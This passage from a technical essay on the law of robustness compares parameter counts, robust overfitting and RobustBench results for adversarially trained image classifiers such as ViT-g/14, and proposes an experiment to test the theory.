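Among the three models trained on ImageNet-1K, robust accuracy rises with the number of parameters per image. But ViT-g/14, trained on DataComp-1B, has about 200 times fewer parameters per image than Swin-L and much higher robust accuracy. Even with a lower dimension of d = 40, nd for DataComp-1B is 5.2 × 10^10, about 50 times the number of parameters in ViT-g/14. The model has slightly less than even the one parameter per image that the counting rule requires.

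This does not violate the law of robustness, because ViT-g/14 probably does not fit most of the noise in its training labels. Its first training stage went through the web images only about four times, whereas ViT-B's went through ImageNet-1K 200 times. Captions are also harder to predict than class labels, because people can describe the same photograph in many ways. To fit them below the noise level, the model would have to memorise which wording went with which photograph.

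ViT-g/14's errors on test images also support this conclusion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested measuring the noise level by the error of good models on unaltered images, which is 9 per cent for the best ordinary ImageNet model. ViT-g/14 has an error of 16 per cent on unaltered images and 29 per cent under attack. But training error can be much lower than test error, so this comparison is only suggestive.

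ViT-g/14 has fewer parameters than images, but that alone does not show that it leaves the noise unfitted. In the earlier two-class example with 3.3 per cent of labels flipped, an exact fit required at least on the order of nε² parameters, or 0.016n. For 1.3 billion images, that is about 2.1 × 10^7, far fewer than ViT-g/14 has. The model may therefore have enough parameters to memorise a small share of wrong labels.

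The later training stages complicate the count further. Wang and colleagues describe DataComp-1B as an addition to ImageNet-1K, and the 38.4 million and 6.4 million images in those stages equal 30 and 5 passes through ImageNet-1K. If those stages used only ImageNet-1K, the model had about 790 parameters for each distinct image in them and could have fitted some of the noise in the ImageNet labels without fitting the noise in the captions.

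More images raise nd, but each one also shows what its class looks like, which helps the model label new images. A model that learns the pattern without memorising the noise benefits from the added images without needing the extra parameters. We would expect such a model to improve with larger datasets, as AdvXL does.

### Robust overfitting

Smoothness on the training images does not guarantee robustness on new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, derived a simple relation between the two. Suppose a function has training error T and Lipschitz constant L, and the attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance r. The attack changes the output by at most Lr, so the training error under attack is at most (√T + Lr)². On new data, the expected error is at least the noise level σ², even without an attack. Subtracting one from the other gives

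robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√T + Lr)².

For example, if 10 per cent of two-class labels are flipped, σ² is 0.36. A model that fits every training label has T = 0. With L = 5 and r = 0.05, its error under attack is at most 0.0625 on the training set but at least 0.36 on new data, a gap of at least about 0.30. With the same r, if L is 12 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the inequality gives no information. The attack might then also cause large errors on the training images.

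The inequality does not show that memorising noise makes the model worse on new images. Without an attack, a model that learned only the underlying pattern would also have an error of about 0.36 on new noisy labels. Its training error would be similar, so there would be no gap between the two.

In practice, continued adversarial training can lower the robust loss on the training images while performance under attack on new images declines. More and colleagues cite Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) for this effect, called robust overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which we measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the weights from the point at which it was highest.

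Bubeck and Sellke suggested that stopping early may also keep a model from fitting below the noise level. Researchers who report their best weights may therefore be reporting models whose size the law does not constrain.

Robust overfitting could also explain some of AdvXL's results. Training ViT-L for longer on ImageNet-1K brought diminishing gains, but Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation after 5.12 billion training samples from DataComp-1B. Training used each DataComp-1B image only four times, so the model had much less opportunity to memorise individual examples.

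More et al. set out to connect robust test error with the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke had called an open problem. For the class of all smooth functions on bounded inputs, they recovered the known lower bound of order n^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant. They then considered only functions whose average error under attack is small. For these, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius r. With an exact fit and unlimited data, the bound approaches σ/r, so an attack within the radius could change the output by about σ.

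ImageNet cannot reach that limit. The proof subtracts a term proportional to n^(−1/d) from the margin ε, and for ImageNet-1K at d = 40, n^(−1/d) is still 0.70. Even for coin-flip labels, with ε = 1, the bound is informative only if an unspecified constant is below about 0.71. The bound also does not contain the number of parameters, p. More and colleagues note that p enters only with an additional assumption such as isoperimetry, so their result cannot convert a target for robust test accuracy into a model size.

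### Why the benchmark does not test the theorem

RobustBench lists each model's accuracy on unaltered and attacked test images, and details such as its architecture and whether it used extra data. It does not record training error or the steepest slope, the two quantities that the law relates.

Robust accuracy also has no natural threshold at which a model becomes robust. Singh and colleagues tested one ConvNeXt-B at several perturbation radii:

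| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.9% |
| 2/255 | 66.9% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% |
| 6/255 | 43.8% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% |

The model in every row has 89 million parameters. Whether that is enough depends on the radius and on how many errors we accept, but the estimate of 10^10 to 10^11 parameters is not tied to a particular radius or error rate.

When Singh and colleagues enlarged a network's test images from 224 × 224 to 256 × 256 pixels without retraining it, robust accuracy rose from 56.1 to 57.3 per cent. The larger images have 31 per cent more values, all of which the attacker can change, so we would predict a harder task if we used the number of values as d. The theorem concerns the images used for training, so this result does not contradict it, but it is another reason not to treat the pixel count as the dimension.

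Some results use Euclidean distance, as the theorem does. ViT-g/14 reached 70.4 per cent against changes of Euclidean length 2, although it had trained only against per-pixel changes. That distance is small for a 224 × 224 image. If pixel values are independent, as in the earlier conversion, such an image has a typical length of 112, and scaling that length to 1 shrinks the attack to about 0.018. A Lipschitz constant of 56 would be small enough to protect an image over that distance, and it would reduce the required number of parameters, nd/L², to about 1/3,100 of nd. Even for DataComp-1B at d = 2,000, this is 8.3 × 10^8 parameters, slightly fewer than ViT-g/14 has. Real pixel values are not independent, but the Euclidean result clearly does not test whether a model needs nd parameters for a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

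The benchmark also tests models only near real photographs, while the Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space. Reznik and colleagues tested four robust classifiers farther from such photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time on the pictures made to set it against another, which is no better than guessing. The majority choice of other people matched a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time.

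Among 17 other robust models, larger models tended to have higher robust accuracy but did not tend to agree more closely with people. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier behaves between and beyond the photographs, where its function may be steep without lowering the score.

A closer test of the estimate would use models of several sizes trained on the same images, with a known share of labels flipped at random. Each model would train until it fitted the flipped labels too, and the experimenters would then search for its steepest slope. For a model with p parameters, the law sets a lower limit on that slope proportional to 1/√p. A search can miss the steepest point, so a low measurement would not refute the law. The test could still show how quickly the measured slopes fall as models grow, and whether they level off near 40 parameters per image or nearer 2,000.
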